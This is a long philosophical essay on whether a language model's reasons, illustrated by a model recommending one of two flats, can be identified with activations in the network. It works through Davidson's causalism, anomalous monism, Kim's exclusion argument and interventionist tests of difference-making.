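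Finding a cause of an action is not the same as finding a reason for it. Sandis points out that the smell of bread may move someone to buy a loaf without being their reason for buying it. Even a desire that helps cause an action may not be a reason for it. In *Action and Rationalization*, Asarnow (2021) describes someone who walks to the library to borrow a book and keeps to the sunny side of the street to avoid ice. Both desires help cause the same walk, but the desire to avoid ice is not a reason for going to the library.

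Suppose the woman had asked for a one-word answer. The model's output "A" would then be both a recommendation of flat A and a short reply, and one of its causes would be a state that registered her request for brevity. That state would have nothing to do with why the model preferred A. Asarnow argues that counting events more finely, as Kim does, wouldn't help, because the recommendation and the short reply would still share their causes. He concludes that a reason must both cause the action and make sense of it under the relevant description. Even with a complete causal trace of the network, researchers would therefore still have to work out what each contributing state represents and whether that bears on the choice of flat.

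### Answers that do without causes

Anscombe's *Intention* appeared in 1957, before Davidson's essay, and she never accepted his alternative. According to Singh's *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, she holds that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. The question doesn't apply to someone who sprays grass killer on a lawn, thinking it is weedkiller, and can only reply, "This is grass killer!?" Nor does it apply when the answer gives only a mental cause. "I saw a face at the window and it made me jump" explains what led someone to knock over a cup, but gives no reason for knocking it over. The question still applies when the answer is "No particular reason", just as the question of how much money is in your pocket still applies when the answer is "none".

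Anscombe holds that reasons are neither causes nor mental states. To give a motive is to *interpret* an action by showing why it made sense to the agent. On this view, no pattern of activation could be the reason, although Singh allows that the agent's mental states must be involved in some way.

This answers Davidson's challenge less clearly in the flat case. Anscombe's question calls for an answer like "because it is nearer your work", rather than a cause such as "I tend to pick whichever flat comes first". But "because it is cheaper" is also the right sort of answer, and a language model can give either reason regardless of what led to its recommendation. Anscombe can appeal to people's knowledge of their own intentional actions, which she thinks doesn't rest on observation. Experiments on language models' self-reports could help settle whether they have anything comparable.

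Glock mentions two further ways to identify the reason acted on, both partly inspired by Wittgenstein. On the first, it is the reason that fits the wider pattern of the agent's thoughts, words and deeds. If the model had chosen the nearer flat in a thousand earlier conversations, nearness would fit the pattern, but the model might still have gone by price this time. On the second, it is the reason that the agent weighed in deliberation. This model wrote nothing before it answered, so any weighing took place in its activations, and it is hard to say what weighing the travel times there could be other than letting them affect the result.

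Carl Ginet's more precise answer, as Capraru reports in *Why are people often rational?*, is that an accompanying intention settles which reason an agent acts on, at least when the agent acts freely. Suppose Amelie has two friends in Chicago, Carol and Steve, and seeing either would be worth the trip. If she goes intending the trip as a way to see Carol, then seeing Carol is her reason for going, whether or not the intention caused her to go.

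On Ginet's view, there is still an internal state to look for, and it could be a computational state, but the evidence for it would have to be of a different kind. Researchers might overwrite the model's intention to find the woman a short commute and see no change in the recommendation. A causalist would take this as a sign that nearness wasn't the reason. For Ginet, it would show only that the intention had no effect on the recommendation, and such an intention can still determine which reason the agent acted on.

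George Wilson and Scott Sehon appeal to purpose instead. Amelie travels *in order to* see Carol, and they hold that this fact about her purpose doesn't reduce to any fact about causes. Sehon grants that each piece of goal-directed behaviour has a causal story, but denies that these stories share natural properties from the standpoint of physical science. If he is right, researchers could trace every step from the listings to "A" without finding the purpose, because it isn't one of the steps. Capraru replies that a common story might exist at a higher level than physics, such as in cognitive science. Natural selection has no general description in physics either, and biologists don't conclude that it is something beyond causes.

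Fritts finds the reason for an action in a larger activity that the action is part of. Someone cracks eggs because she is making omelettes, and this explains the cracking by showing that it is part of making omelettes. On this view, the model would have recommended A because it was finding the woman a flat near her work. That activity is spread over the whole conversation, so it can't be identical to the network's state of holding $v$ just before it produced "A".

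Capraru thinks that some of these proposals meet Davidson's original challenge, but he raises a new one. People very often do what they have reason to do, and we can predict their actions from their reasons. This would look like an enormous coincidence if reasons did not cause actions. The challenge is especially hard to avoid with a network. Suppose its recommendations follow the travel times over thousands of conversations. The travel times can reach the output only through the computation, so something in the computation must produce the match.

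A non-causalist can admit this and still deny that causation *makes* nearness the reason. Capraru replies that we would then need to know why the reason acted on and the cause regularly occur together. He claims only to have shifted the burden of proof back to the non-causalists, not to have refuted them.

### Considerations that settle a question

Hieronymi agrees with Davidson that we want to know why an agent actually acted, and that listing what could be said for the action won't tell us. But she disagrees with him about what reasons are. For her, a reason is a consideration that bears on a question, such as whether to leave a meeting or which flat to recommend. On her account, we explain an action done for reasons by saying that the agent took certain considerations to settle the question of whether to act, thereby intended to act, and carried out that intention.

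Hieronymi's account separates the reason from the explanation of the action, which Davidson's phrase "reasons are causes" puts together. The reason is that A is nearer, which is not a state of the model. The explanation is that the model took A's nearness to settle which flat to recommend and recommended A accordingly. Hieronymi leaves open whether the relation between that fact and the action is causal. Her account therefore rules out identifying the *reason* with an activation, but it doesn't rule out identifying an activation with the model's *taking nearness to settle the question*, which is close to what "reason state" means.

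Glock also holds that the reason is what the agent believes, rather than the believing. He cites a remark from Friedrich Waismann's summary of Wittgenstein. If someone challenges a sum I have worked out, the laws of arithmetic can justify it, but the fact that I had those laws in mind cannot. Having them in mind may still be what caused me to calculate as I did. Glock concludes that Davidson's slogan is strictly false, but that explanations by reasons may still refer to causes, such as the agent's coming to believe something. This seems the most reasonable position for the flat case, because the woman's answer can be about the flats while the researchers look for the state through which the flats' locations affected the recommendation.

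### The right cause by the wrong route

Causalism has a difficulty of its own, and Davidson gave the best-known example. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his grip slackens. They would make sense of letting go, and they caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally or for that reason. Philosophers call such cases *deviant causal chains*.

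The causal chain can also go wrong outside the agent. In a case from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. David Armstrong suggested that the chain of events must roughly match the agent's practical reasoning. This may handle the gunman's case, since his plan didn't include the stampede. It doesn't handle the climber's, because we would still have to say how his attitudes must bring about the loosening. Davidson came to say that attitudes must cause an action "in the right way", but he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

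Anscombe thought the problem was fatal to causalism. Hieronymi's account avoids it, because a climber who loses his grip from nervousness has not settled the question of whether to let go. But she admits that she gets this result without analysing what it is to settle a question.

Something similar could happen in a network. Suppose that $v$ does represent A as nearer and as better for that reason, but that its numbers are unusually large this time. When the network rescales its activations, everything else becomes too small for the later layers to compare the flats. They default to naming whichever flat the user listed first, which happens to be A. The right state has caused the right output, but through its size and not through what it represents, much as the climber's thought worked through his nerves.

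A simple intervention might not reveal this. Suppose that without $v$ the model would have asked the woman a question instead of recommending a flat. Researchers who removed $v$ and got no recommendation might conclude that the model had acted on nearness. A better test would be to replace $v$ with an equally large pattern from a conversation in which B was nearer. The model should then favour B if it is using what the pattern represents, but on the deviant route it would still say "A".

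Even that test can give a misleading result. The pattern for "A is nearer" might directly raise the score of the letter "A", and the pattern for "B is nearer" the score of the letter "B", without the system comparing the flats. Swapping the patterns would then still change the answer as expected. Relabelling the flats "1" and "2" would reveal this. Each test excludes some wrong routes, but no list of tests defines the right route in general, a problem Davidson could not solve.

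The deviant case is also an argument for identifying the reason state with the larger candidate, which includes the later layers as well as $v$. In that case the network holds $v$, and $v$ causes "A", but the model doesn't act on nearness. A reason state includes acting on the consideration, so it can't consist only of holding $v$.

### Giving a reason as taking on a commitment

Everything so far treats a stated reason as a report of how an action came about. Robert Brandom instead sees giving reasons as a social practice with rules. Someone who gives a reason takes on commitments, much like someone who makes a promise. If what they said turns out to clash with something else, they can lose their entitlement to it and must then repair or withdraw it.

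Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applies this standard to one short answer from the model Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad read the answer as a bundle of commitments and tested it by forcing a shift to morally loaded vocabulary and by stipulating an empirical finding that contradicted one of the model's optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it did not cleanly own its withdrawals. Muhammad concludes that such explanations are tools that people use in giving and asking for reasons, and that the models are not yet unambiguous participants in that practice. One answer from one model is weak evidence, and deciding what counts as owning a withdrawal takes some interpretation.

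On this view, by saying "because it is nearer your work", the model commits itself to the claims that A is nearer and that nearness matters to the choice. If the woman replies that the bus times were wrong and the two flats are equally far away, the model should drop the reason and either find another or reconsider the recommendation. She doesn't need access to the activations to check whether it does. A commitment, like a debt, is a standing that a speaker has with other people, so looking for it in a layer of the network makes no more sense than looking for a debt in the borrower's brain. Researchers could, however, look for the states that lead a model to keep its commitments.

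But a model could honour all these commitments and still have acted on price. It could defend nearness under questioning, then withdraw it when the bus times turned out to be wrong and cite the rent instead, even though the rent had determined its recommendation from the start. A model could also correctly name the consideration that caused its recommendation, then refuse to give that consideration up when the woman showed it to be false. The commitments may matter more to someone who wants advice she can argue with, but a user who suspects the model of steering her towards certain landlords needs to know what caused the recommendation.

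## Identity without laws linking reasons to computations

Donald Davidson's account of mental events suggests that researchers could identify a reason with a computation without first finding a law connecting the two. Charles Taylor held that unless a given mental event always comes with a given brain process, we have no ground for even suggesting a general identity between them. Davidson replied that this confuses token identity (between particular events) with type identity (between kinds of event), since only a *kind* of event can "always" come with anything. In *Mental Events*, Davidson (1970) goes further and uses the lack of laws connecting mental and physical kinds as a premise in an argument that particular mental events are physical events, a position called anomalous monism.

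### The argument of "Mental Events"

Davidson starts from three principles:

1. At least some mental events cause physical events or have physical causes.
2. When one event causes another, the two fall under a strict law.
3. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

Mental events can help cause physical ones. If someone sank the *Bismarck*, for example, then perceptions, calculations and decisions helped cause it to sink. A law is strict if it covers everything that could prevent the effect, so it needs no "other things being equal" clause. A strict law can still be probabilistic, as long as no further information would improve the prediction.

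The principles seem inconsistent because, if decisions cause ships to sink and causation requires strict laws, there should be strict laws about decisions. Davidson replies that events fall under laws only when described in certain ways. He calls an event mental if it has a description in the vocabulary of propositional attitudes, and physical if it has one in the vocabulary of physics, so one event can be both. A cause and its effect must have *some* descriptions that fit a strict law, but that law need not mention decisions.

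Token identity then follows:

1. Suppose that a mental event $m$ caused a physical event $p$.
2. Then $m$ and $p$ have descriptions under which they fall under a strict law.
3. That law doesn't use mental vocabulary, because no strict law does.
4. So the law is physical, and $m$ has a physical description.
5. An event with a physical description is a physical event, so $m$ is a physical event.

The same reasoning works if $p$ caused $m$. Step 4 assumes that a strict law must be physical if it isn't mental. Davidson assumes this because he expects physics to form a *closed* system, in which nothing outside the theory's subject matter interferes. Psychology can't be closed, since a blow to the head can disrupt any psychological regularity. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his work contains no conclusive argument that only physics could have strict laws.

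The proof needs no experiments, and it implies that we can know a mental event is identical with some physical event without knowing which one. It also separates whether mental events are physical events from whether laws link the two, questions that people tend to conflate. Davidson accepts the identity but denies the laws. Most materialists accept both, Descartes's followers deny both, and others accept the laws but hold that the correlated events are distinct.

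### Why Davidson denies the laws

Davidson accepts that there are regularities. Burned children avoid flames, for example, and a rough generalisation like this gives us good reason to expect the pattern to continue. But he denies that we could make such a generalisation more and more precise without limit, as physicists can with theirs by adding further physical conditions.

Davidson asks us to try saying, in purely behavioural terms, what it is for a man to believe that there is life on Mars. We might say that he makes the sound "Yes" when someone asks him. But that shows the belief only if he understands English, took the sounds as a question and meant to answer it. Each condition we add to the definition brings in another mental state. Similarly, recommending the nearer flat shows that a model treats nearness as a reason only if it believes the travel times, has understood the request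 and isn't following some other instruction. We ascribe each attitude as part of a whole pattern of attitudes, a feature philosophers call *holism*.

Holism alone can't rule out strict laws, because physical measurement is holistic too. We can assign lengths only if "longer than" is transitive, meaning that if $a$ is longer than $b$ and $b$ is longer than $c$, then $a$ is longer than $c$. If three rods seemed to break this rule, we would suspect the measurement or doubt that the rods were rigid before we gave up the rule.

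For Davidson, the important difference is that the corresponding rules for attitudes are norms of *rationality*. In his essay collection *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he imagines a woman who believes that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If something she says seems to show that she also believes Tahiti is west of Honolulu, we have probably misinterpreted her. The reason is that beliefs are largely the beliefs they are because of their logical relations to one another, not that surveys have found such contradictions to be rare. Someone who broke the simplest of these relations everywhere would have no identifiable beliefs. An interpreter therefore has to find a person largely rational, a requirement that physicists don't face when they describe quarks.

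This gives the two vocabularies different sources of evidence. Suppose a strict law tied a belief to a brain state. We might then have to ascribe the belief to someone even though everything else they thought and did counted against it. Davidson thinks that if we did, we would no longer be talking about belief.

Kim tried to turn this into a proper proof. Let $M_1$ be believing that A is nearer than B, and $M_2$ believing that B is farther than A. Rationality links the two so closely that we wouldn't ascribe the first without the second. Now suppose that there were strict laws

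$$M_1 \leftrightarrow P_1 \quad\text{and}\quad M_2 \leftrightarrow P_2,$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are physical states. A physical law $P_1 \rightarrow P_2$ would then explain why anyone with the first belief has the second. But physical laws could have been different, so the link between the beliefs could have been different too, and it would no longer be part of what believing is. To keep the link necessary, Kim concludes, Davidson has to reject the laws that pair beliefs with physical states.

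But Davidson doesn't think the rational links are strict either, since people are sometimes irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia reviews several other reconstructions of his argument and finds problems with each. It concludes that we still lack a clear argument from rationality to the absence of laws. Davidson said that his case didn't amount to a proof.

### The argument applied to a neural network

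Davidson wrote about computers but didn't test his three principles on a neural network. Doing so requires additions to his argument that he might not have accepted.

If the model has a reason state at all, it easily satisfies the principle that mental events interact with physical ones, because the listings would be among the state's causes and the output "A" among its effects. But Davidson set demanding conditions for having any thoughts. He wrote in 1990 that a computer reporting that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin on Tuesdays doesn't know this, because it doesn't know what a flight is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week. To have one belief, it would need a great many others. This requirement gives much less reason for doubt now that language models can discuss flights, Turin and Tuesdays at length.

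Davidson's other condition is harder to meet. He held that thoughts about dogs require a history of direct or indirect causal dealings with dogs. A computer that has never encountered a dog may mean nothing by "That's a dog", even if its programmers knew dogs well. Language models learned the word "flat" from people who had lived in flats, and it isn't clear whether Davidson would have counted that as the right sort of history. If that history doesn't count, the argument can't proceed, because there is no mental event to identify with anything.

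Given a network's weights and the text so far, an exact rule fixes every activation and the probability of every next token. Nobody has anything comparable for a brain. But the rule isn't a strict law of the kind the proof requires, because it describes only what the computer does when it works properly, and a power cut or a faulty chip can interrupt it at any point. The laws that hold without that qualification would be laws of physics about the hardware, so the proof would show that the model's reason state was a physical event in a data centre. To conclude that it was a *computational* event, we need the further premise that the machine was carrying out some part of the program when this physical event occurred, and that the event was part of its doing so. That premise seems safe enough for a run without faults, but Davidson's principles don't supply it.

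The proof also doesn't identify the reason state with $v$, the pattern that the researchers traced in a middle layer. The rule computes each layer's lists from whole lists at many positions, and $v$ is only part of that input. Davidson came to think that strict physical laws similarly concern the distribution of forces and matter over a whole region, which may be much larger than the person whose action we want to explain. So the description of the reason state that fits the rule may describe most of the network.

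The strongest objection to the denial of laws is that researchers with access to the full program can read every weight, so it seems they should be able to work out which activations go with which reasons. Davidson discussed an early version of this objection in his 1973 essay *The Material Mind*. He imagines Art, an artificial man physically just like a natural one, whose makers know his physics completely and can predict every movement. They still can't tell from his physics alone what Art means by "There's a whale". That depends on what he would say if he learned that the thing wasn't a mammal, which depends on what he means by "mammal", and so on. His makers have to interpret him as they would anyone else.

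Davidson later made the same point about programs. A program specifies operations on symbols by their form, but not what the symbols stand for in the world. He compares us to a man who is counting sheep but has forgotten the words "sheep" and "goat". The man can number the animals and correctly list the sheep as 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12, but he can't use the list to classify animal 13. In the same way, we might identify each past mental event with a physical event and still have no physical way to classify the next one.

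Some of the reasons for thinking that the list could never become a law are weaker for a network. Its numbers have limited precision and its input has a limited length, so it has only finitely many possible states. If those states settle what its reasons are, there is a complete, though astronomically long, list of the states in which it treats nearness as a reason. Davidson allowed for such a list, but denied that it would be a law, because its entries would not support one another. Some of his defenders add that laws about complete physical states would be useless for prediction, since the exact conditions would never recur. But an engineer can recreate a network's conditions by running the same text through the same weights under the same settings. Researchers can also return to the moment before the recommendation and ask the model anything they like, so they can gather far more of the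 evidence than anyone could about a person.

Interpreters can't settle what an AI system's reasons are from its program alone. Suppose a probe has correctly identified "treating nearness as a reason" in ten thousand conversations, and now gives a positive result for a model that consistently picks the farther flat, says it prefers long commutes and plans accordingly. We would conclude that the probe was wrong. The holism of interpretation therefore survives full access to the program, though in a modest form. The whole pattern of what the system says and does outweighs any single activation, but this doesn't show that exceptions to a well-tested correlation must occur.

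*Causal Stance* (2026) argues that if mental states depend on physical states and obey no strict laws, then the physical laws can't be strict either. A neural network seems to be a counterexample, because its update rule determines the next activations exactly, whether or not anyone can state exact laws about its reasons.

### Whether the reason does any work

Critics of anomalous monism, including Kim and Ernest Sosa, argue that Davidson's view makes mental properties causally irrelevant. On their reading, the reason state is a cause, but it has its effects because of its physical properties. Its being a *reason* contributes nothing, just as a bomb's news value contributes nothing to the collapse of a bridge. Kim's exclusion argument extends the objection to other views that keep mental and physical properties distinct.

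One argument for this conclusion relies on an invalid inference. Ted Honderich observed that, on Davidson's principles, an event must have physical properties to cause anything, and inferred that it causes things only by virtue of those properties. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* points out, properties can be necessary for causation without being responsible for it.

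Davidson answered his critics in "Thinking Causes", published in Heil and Mele (1993), *Mental Causation*, alongside replies by Kim, Sosa and Brian McLaughlin. His basic answer was that events don't cause things *as* events of any particular sort. He gave two further answers to those who still wanted to know whether mental properties *matter*.

One of Davidson's arguments relies on *supervenience*, the principle that two events can't differ mentally without differing physically. If the model had not treated nearness as a reason, something in its physical state would have been different, and physical differences affect what an event causes. But too many properties meet this condition. For example, two states can't differ in whether a given layer has an even number of positive entries without differing in their activations. That property passes Davidson's test, yet nobody would cite it to explain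 a recommendation.

His better answer is that he denied only *strict* laws about the mental, and allowed generalisations that hold other things being equal. One such generalisation could be that when this model treats nearness as a reason, it tends to recommend the nearer flat. Researchers could use it to predict new cases, and test it by changing the listings. McLaughlin had already used such hedged laws in 1989 to defend the view that mental properties have a role in explanation. There is unlikely to be a similar generalisation about even numbers of positive entries.

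Sosa objected that if a hedged law is enough to make a property matter to what an event causes, it is unclear why causation should require strict laws. Davidson's defenders can reply that hedged laws hold only because the underlying mechanisms obey strict ones. That is a reasonable description of a network, in which any tendency to favour nearer flats must come from layers that follow the update rule exactly, but it may not hold for all causation.

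### Causes without strict laws

Anscombe thought that one event could cause another without a strict law covering the case. We can be sure that striking a match lit it, even though we know that many struck matches don't light. Davidson could reply that a strict law does cover the case in some other vocabulary, perhaps one that nobody has worked out yet. But that doesn't explain why we should believe such a law exists.

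In 1995 Davidson tried to justify the premise that events related as cause and effect fall under strict laws. He argued that we need some way of telling real changes from mere changes of description, and that only the predicates that appear in laws pick out real changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that hedged laws would distinguish the two just as well. If the objection is right, the proof of token identity fails, because a mental event could cause a physical one without having any description that fits a strict physical law.

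For the flats, losing Davidson's proof would matter less than it seems, because the interventions that compare $v$'s causes and effects with those of the reason state don't depend on any strict law. Their results could support a token identity even if the proof is unsound, and unlike the proof, they concern a particular state.

### Which state it is

A common complaint about anomalous monism is that it is too uninformative to be useful. Someone could accept every step of the argument and still have no idea where in the network to look for a reason. Drew Leder argued that the problem is more basic, because we could identify a mental event with a particular physical event only by using correlations between *kinds* of event. In a single case, we couldn't distinguish the event that is the reason from others that merely happened alongside it.

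The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that this confuses how we discover an identity with what the identity consists in. Researchers may need to study hundreds of conversations to find $v$, and the correlations they rely on may all have exceptions. Davidson's view permits such correlations. So Leder's argument doesn't refute token identity, but the complaint about usefulness still holds, because anomalous monism gives researchers no method for finding the state.

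With such methods, an interpretability researcher could accept Davidson's view and still claim that a particular episode of treating nearness as a reason *is* a particular computational event. The evidence would be that the event has the right causes and effects, and that the model's other answers make sense on that reading. The researcher could also use the fact that similar computational patterns usually go with similar reasons in this model to predict its next recommendation.

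On Davidson's view, no general dictionary from activations to reasons could hold without exception, and its entries would need checking against the rest of what the system says and does. Some methods for putting activations into words in effect build such a dictionary. Researchers could still use it as a source of well-supported guesses, but they would have to correct any entry that conflicted with the best overall interpretation of the model.

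## Whether the computational cause leaves the reason anything to explain

An engineer who has the network's weights, and its activations just before it answered, can calculate that it will output "A" without mentioning reasons. If those weights and activations were enough to produce the recommendation, it is hard to see what difference it made that the model treated nearness as a reason. Kim pressed this problem for minds and brains. Suppose that Jennie eats a peach because she wants one. If her brain state was enough to make her eat it, it is hard to see what difference her wanting it made. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* breaks Kim's exclusion argument into four principles that are each plausible but seem inconsistent together.

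1. Her wanting a peach causes her to eat it.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, so her eating the peach has one in her nerves and muscles.
3. Her wanting the peach is distinct from that physical cause.
4. No event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless independent causes happen to converge on it, as when a dropped match and a bolt of lightning set fire to the same house.

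Jennie's desire depends on the state of her brain, so it is not an independent cause like the lightning. The physical cause therefore excludes it, which contradicts the first principle. Kim needs a slightly stronger version of the fourth principle, on which a sufficient cause rules out even other partial causes. Otherwise Jennie's desire could still be one cause among several.

The same argument applies to the flats example. Suppose the model's treating nearness as a reason caused it to recommend A. Its weights and activations, along with any random number it used to choose a token, were sufficient for it to output "A". If the reason state is distinct from this computational state, the fourth principle implies that the reason state did not cause the recommendation after all. The second premise is better supported here than it is for Jennie, because researchers can rerun the network exactly.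 But the sufficient cause is the whole set of values, not just $v$.

This argument is hard to confine to reasons. Two computers with different chips can hold the same activations, so the voltages in a particular machine would exclude the activations as a cause, just as the activations excluded the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* points out that the argument threatens every property that different physical states can realize, including those that biologists and geologists study. Some philosophers take this as a sign that the argument is wrong. Others reply that we still need to explain how such properties can be causes. Either way, the argument doesn't support the view that the activations, rather than the reason, were the real cause.

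Full identity answers the argument by denying the third premise. If treating nearness as a reason *is* having certain activations, there is only one property, described in two ways, so there is no second property to exclude. Realization doesn't obviously help, because if other activations could also have realized the reason state, it is still distinct from these activations. One proposal is that the realized state's causal powers are a subset of its realizer's, so the two don't compete as causes, just as Gus and his foot don't compete when he steps on Lilian's toe and both hurt her. But if the activations already have every power in the subset, Kim can still ask what the reason adds.

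### Causes as things one could change

Kim's argument is about sufficient causes, but something can be sufficient for an outcome without causing it. If a man takes a contraceptive pill, that guarantees he won't get pregnant, yet the pill makes no difference. List and Menzies use this example in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* to argue that causes must make a difference to their effects.

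James Woodward's *interventionism* develops a similar idea. His *Downward Causation and Levels* defends a version on which $X$ causes $Y$ if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ in a regular way, at least in some range of circumstances. $X$ and $Y$ are variables, such as a gas's temperature or whether a model treats nearness as decisive. The intervention mustn't affect $Y$ except through $X$. If researchers added "always recommend the first flat" to the prompt, the output might change, but they would learn little about the effect of nearness.

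One of Woodward's examples is an experiment much like those researchers perform on networks. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used a voltage clamp to hold the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane at chosen levels, and observed how the channels in the membrane responded. The voltage belongs to the membrane as a whole, and many arrangements of charge can produce the same voltage. It still counts as a cause, because the channels respond the same way whichever arrangement produces it.

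For any higher-level variable to be a cause, Woodward requires that setting it to a given value have the same effect, or nearly the same, however the lower-level details realize that value. If making a model treat nearness as decisive led it to recommend "A" with some activations and "B" with others, the intervention would be ambiguous, and the variable would not be a cause of the recommendation.

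### The pigeon and the scarlet patch

Stephen Yablo's best-known example concerns a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck at red things and nothing else. She sees a scarlet patch and pecks. The patch's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but saying that she pecked because it was scarlet suggests that she would have ignored a crimson one. The patch's being red is *proportional* to the effect, meaning that it is specific enough to account for the peck and no more specific than necessary.

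List and Menzies turn this into a pair of conditions. The presence of $F$ makes a difference to the presence of $G$ if and only if

$$\text{(i)}\;\; F \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} G \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{(ii)}\;\; \neg F \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \neg G,$$

where $P \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} Q$ means that $Q$ holds in all the situations most like the actual one in which $P$ holds. These may include several situations besides the actual one, so (i) can fail even when $F$ and $G$ both occurred. Suppose that a patient recovers after taking 150 mg of a drug, and that any dose of at least 150 mg works but lower doses don't. "More than 50 mg" fails (i), because 100 mg would not have cured the patient. "Exactly 150 mg" fails (ii), because 200 mg would have. "At least 150 mg" satisfies both.

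List and Menzies apply their conditions for difference-making to an experiment by Richard Andersen and colleagues, who recorded neurons in monkeys and used the firing rates to predict, with 67.5 per cent accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Very different sequences of firing can have the same average rate. List and Menzies argue that if one exact sequence had not occurred, another that realized the same intention would have, and the monkey would have made the same reach. They conclude that the intention, rather than the exact sequence, makes a difference to the reach. They call this *downwards exclusion*, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

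### A network with two numbers

The same test can be applied to an invented network. In the original flat case, A was both nearer and cheaper, so suppose that B's rent falls to £750 and price now favours B. Suppose also that one middle layer holds just two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and that the later layers compute

$$s = x + y - 10, \qquad P(\text{"A"}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The 10 represents the influence of B's lower rent. The model recommends whichever flat is more probable, so it recommends A when $s$ is positive. We can say that the network treats nearness as decisive when $x + y > 10$. Its actual activations were (7, 5), but slightly different wording in the listings could easily have produced any of the others below.

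| Activation | Nearness decisive? | $s$ | Probability of "A" | Recommendation | Recommendation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 5) | Yes | 2 | 0.88 | A | A |
| (6, 5) | Yes | 1 | 0.73 | A | B |
| (8, 6) | Yes | 4 | 0.98 | A | B |
| (4, 5) | No | −1 | 0.27 | B | B |
| (3, 4) | No | −3 | 0.05 | B | B |

Before retraining, the network's reason, treating nearness as decisive, made the difference by List and Menzies's test. It meets both conditions, since all three activations that realize it lead to A and the other two lead to B. Holding exactly (7, 5) did not make the difference, because it meets only the first condition. A network that held (6, 5) or (8, 6) instead would still have recommended A.

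Now suppose that engineers retrain the later layers so that only (7, 5) leads to A. If the first three activations still count as treating nearness as decisive, the reason fails condition (i), because two of them lead to B. The vector (7, 5) meets both conditions. This is *upwards exclusion*, as in the case of a pigeon that pecks only at one exact shade of red.

One could object that a network that holds (6, 5) and recommends B isn't treating nearness as decisive. That seems right, but then (7, 5) is the only activation that realizes the reason in this network. List and Menzies suggest that when an effect depends this closely on how a higher-level property is realized, we may have grounds for identifying the property with its realizer. The reason would then still explain the recommendation, because it would be identical to the vector.

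The reason and the vector can also both make a difference. If no likely rewording would have produced (6, 5) or (8, 6), then every likely alternative to (7, 5) leads to B, and the vector makes a difference too. List and Menzies prove that whether causes at two levels exclude each other depends on the system, so reflecting on the concept of causation can't settle the question, as Kim supposed it could.

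As with the label "nearness-reason feature", the explanation would be empty if researchers had no independent way of picking out the set. They might check whether the same activations lead the model to rank nearer flats first among other, more expensive flats. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that interventionist standards can favour explanations so abstract that they are almost vacuous. For example, the woman would learn nothing from "It was in one of the states that lead to A", even though this explanation meets both conditions perfectly.

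The reason passes a test that the vector fails, but this difference does not by itself refute the identity claim by Leibniz's law, because the test compares two properties (treating nearness as decisive and holding exactly the vector (7, 5)). On Davidson's view of events, one particular state can have both properties, though on Kim's there would be two states.

### Objections to making proportionality a condition on causes

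List and Menzies's conditions rule out many ordinary causes. Socrates died because he drank hemlock, but his executioners could have used another poison. McDonnell, in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, argues that List and Menzies must therefore say that poison killed him and hemlock didn't. They could reply that this depends on whether he would otherwise have been given another poison. But the pigeon example doesn't specify that a crimson patch would have replaced the scarlet one either, and they need that assumption to get their result.

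McDonnell's other main example is standard in the literature on causation. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, but if she hadn't thrown it, Billy would have broken the window. Her throw plainly caused the break, yet it fails condition (ii). The original flats raise the same difficulty. Suppose the model acted on nearness but would otherwise have gone by price, and would still have recommended A. Nearness then made no difference by List and Menzies's test, which is the wrong answer to the woman's question. Researchers can get a better answer with Woodward's method, by holding the alternative fixed (for example, setting the rents equal) and checking whether nearness changes the recommendation.

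McDonnell concludes that proportionality improves explanations but is not a requirement on causes. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, also denies that causes must be proportional, and allows that true causal claims can differ in how proportional they are. This view seems more plausible, but if the reason and the vector can both be causes, the pigeon example is no longer a reply to Kim's argument, which concerns causes and not explanations. We would have to reject his fourth principle directly, on the grounds that a state and its realizer are too closely connected to compete as causes.

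Kim also has a reply to the whole approach, which is that a cause *produces* its effect, and he takes this to be a stronger relation than making a difference. List and Menzies object that he never explains what production is. Raatikainen (2018) goes further in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, arguing that Kim's premises don't fit well with any systematic theory of causation. A network has at least a natural candidate for production, since each layer's values determine the next layer's. But if production requires the most basic physical process, that process is in the chips, and the activations don't produce anything either.

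A more technical objection starts from the fact that experimenters testing one variable normally hold other possible causes constant. As Blanchard (2023) explains, Michael Baumgartner argues that an intervention on a mental property would therefore have to leave its physical realizer unchanged, which is impossible. In the invented network, nobody can stop the model from treating nearness as decisive while leaving the activation at (7, 5). Baumgartner concludes that, on interventionist principles, mental properties have no effects.

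In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, Woodward (2022) rejects the demand to hold the realizer fixed, because an intervention on a higher-level variable also changes its realizer, which is not a separate cause that could confound the result. We can't raise a gas's temperature while keeping every molecule's velocity the same, but we don't conclude that temperature has no effect on pressure. Gebharter (2024) instead proposes that the higher-level property depends only probabilistically on the lower-level one. This helps little with the invented network, where the two numbers fully determine whether nearness is decisive.

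Replacing (7, 5) with (4, 5) changes everything the activation encodes, so researchers can still misidentify why the recommendation changed. If the activation also encoded the order of the flats, the recommendation might change for that reason. Researchers can test for this by trying many replacements, both inside and outside the set. If the output changes only when the activation leaves the set, the other information it encodes probably wasn't responsible.

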